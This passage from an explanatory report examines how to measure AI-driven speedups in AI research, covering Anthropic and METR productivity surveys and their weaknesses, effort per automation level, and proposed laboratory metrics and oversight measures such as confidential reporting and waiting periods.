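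The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the trend to change suddenly. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to major results within a few years by working with enormous persistence on problems within their reach. The comparison is weaker for research that needs a training run to test each idea, because repeated attempts then cost much more.

### What people say about their own productivity

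Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain from AI comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. They were to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The survey asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. These can differ when AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two weeks. That is a large speed-up, but the display may add little to the project, and the researcher would not have built it without AI.

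The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. On the three questions about the value of their work, the median multipliers were between 1.4 and 2. For example, respondents estimated how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. METR considers value closer to what matters for the pace of AI research.

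METR also asked about past and future years, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents therefore thought that better tools had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.5 in the first year, and expected them to multiply it by 1.25 in the second. If *p* in the worked example falls like this, research that gets harder at a steady rate will start to take more human work. The forecast may be too cautious.

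There are good reasons to distrust all these answers. In an earlier experiment, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 per cent of the people contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

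Productivity gains are hard to measure even from records of the work. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time AI had saved them in January. The estimated savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but covered only tasks for which the staff had chosen to use an agent. METR treats these estimates as a loose upper limit on the gain in productivity.

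Randomised experiments could give a firmer answer, because they compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who are not. But they are becoming harder to run, because the more AI helps, the more extra time a task takes without it. METR (2026) also reports selection problems, in both tasks and participants, that better compliance would reduce. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay for participants.

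METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objects to the company's reliance on staff surveys. It adds that AI research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it. A company that waits for full automation before checking for a speedup could therefore check too late.

### Did each level take less effort?

In Anthropic's history of its own work, the periods of handwritten code and of chatbots each lasted about two years, and the period of coding agents lasted about one, so the periods may be getting shorter. But Anthropic drew the boundaries afterwards, and its staff and supply of chips grew throughout.

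The dates on which a laboratory reaches each level of automation are a poor measure of the effort each level took. In an invented example, two laboratories reach three levels on the same dates. The first has 300 researchers and 10,000 chips throughout. The second starts with the same resources but expands to 450 researchers and 40,000 chips for the second level, and to 600 researchers and 160,000 chips for the third.

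| Level | Elapsed time | First laboratory: person-years | First laboratory: chip-years | Second laboratory: person-years | Second laboratory: chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 300 | 10,000 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8 months | 200 | 6,667 | 300 | 26,667 |
| 3 | 6 months | 150 | 5,000 | 300 | 80,000 |

Every kind of effort falls in the first laboratory, while in the second, human work stays level and machine work rises eightfold. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published look more like the second laboratory's for machine work, since agents do far more of it than a year ago. The figures also show that people do less of each routine task, but they don't show whether the companies used fewer person-years to reach one level than to reach the level before it.

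Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that laboratories could track. Together, five of them would supply much of the missing information:

| Measure | What a laboratory would record | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments, directing agents and checking their work | How human work is changing, including the checking |
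| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Total human work |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to each research activity | How much machine work agents and experiments take |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score | A measure of progress to divide the effort by |

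Chan and colleagues suggest that software could record how researchers spend their time by having an AI system classify what is on their screens. This would avoid relying on people's memories, and would show whether time saved on writing code goes into reviewing it. It would miss time spent thinking away from a computer and can't measure how tiring the work is. Researchers might also find it annoying.

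The human share of research can fall even when the amount of human work does not, so shares are misleading without totals. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on research, half of it on people. If its budget doubles and the share for people falls to a quarter, it still spends $50 million on them. Headcount can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect that human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because people with good tools achieve more. A laboratory might then hire more researchers even though each result takes less human work.

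Chan and colleagues point out that computing efficiency, as a measure of progress, doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or from the effect of larger training runs, and doesn't show the highest score a model can reach. A laboratory could cut the computation needed for an old ability to a tenth while making no progress on new ones. To estimate the effort per step, one would have to choose a comparable improvement for each generation, then add up all the human hours and computation that went into it, including failed experiments, checking and running agents.

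The fall in human work could come from better models, more chips, or researchers who have learned to use agents well. Sunehag's test would separate these causes better if a laboratory applied it to an older and a newer model with the same chips. If the newer model needed less human work but more computation, the laboratory would know that it had replaced human work with computation.

Laboratories may be reluctant to publish some of this, since showing how they divide computing power or working hours could reveal their plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect such data confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. TheDATA they would have laboratories report this way includes their use of computing power and the capital share.

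Better data would not settle how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published several measures of automation and oversight, but no thresholds at which it would limit the work. Chan and colleagues also propose counting defects afterwards, but this reveals that people paid too little attention only after the harm has occurred. One suggestion is a compulsory waiting period before a laboratory may use a new model for AI research. Like the 30-day training run, it would set a minimum time for every round, however little work the round took.
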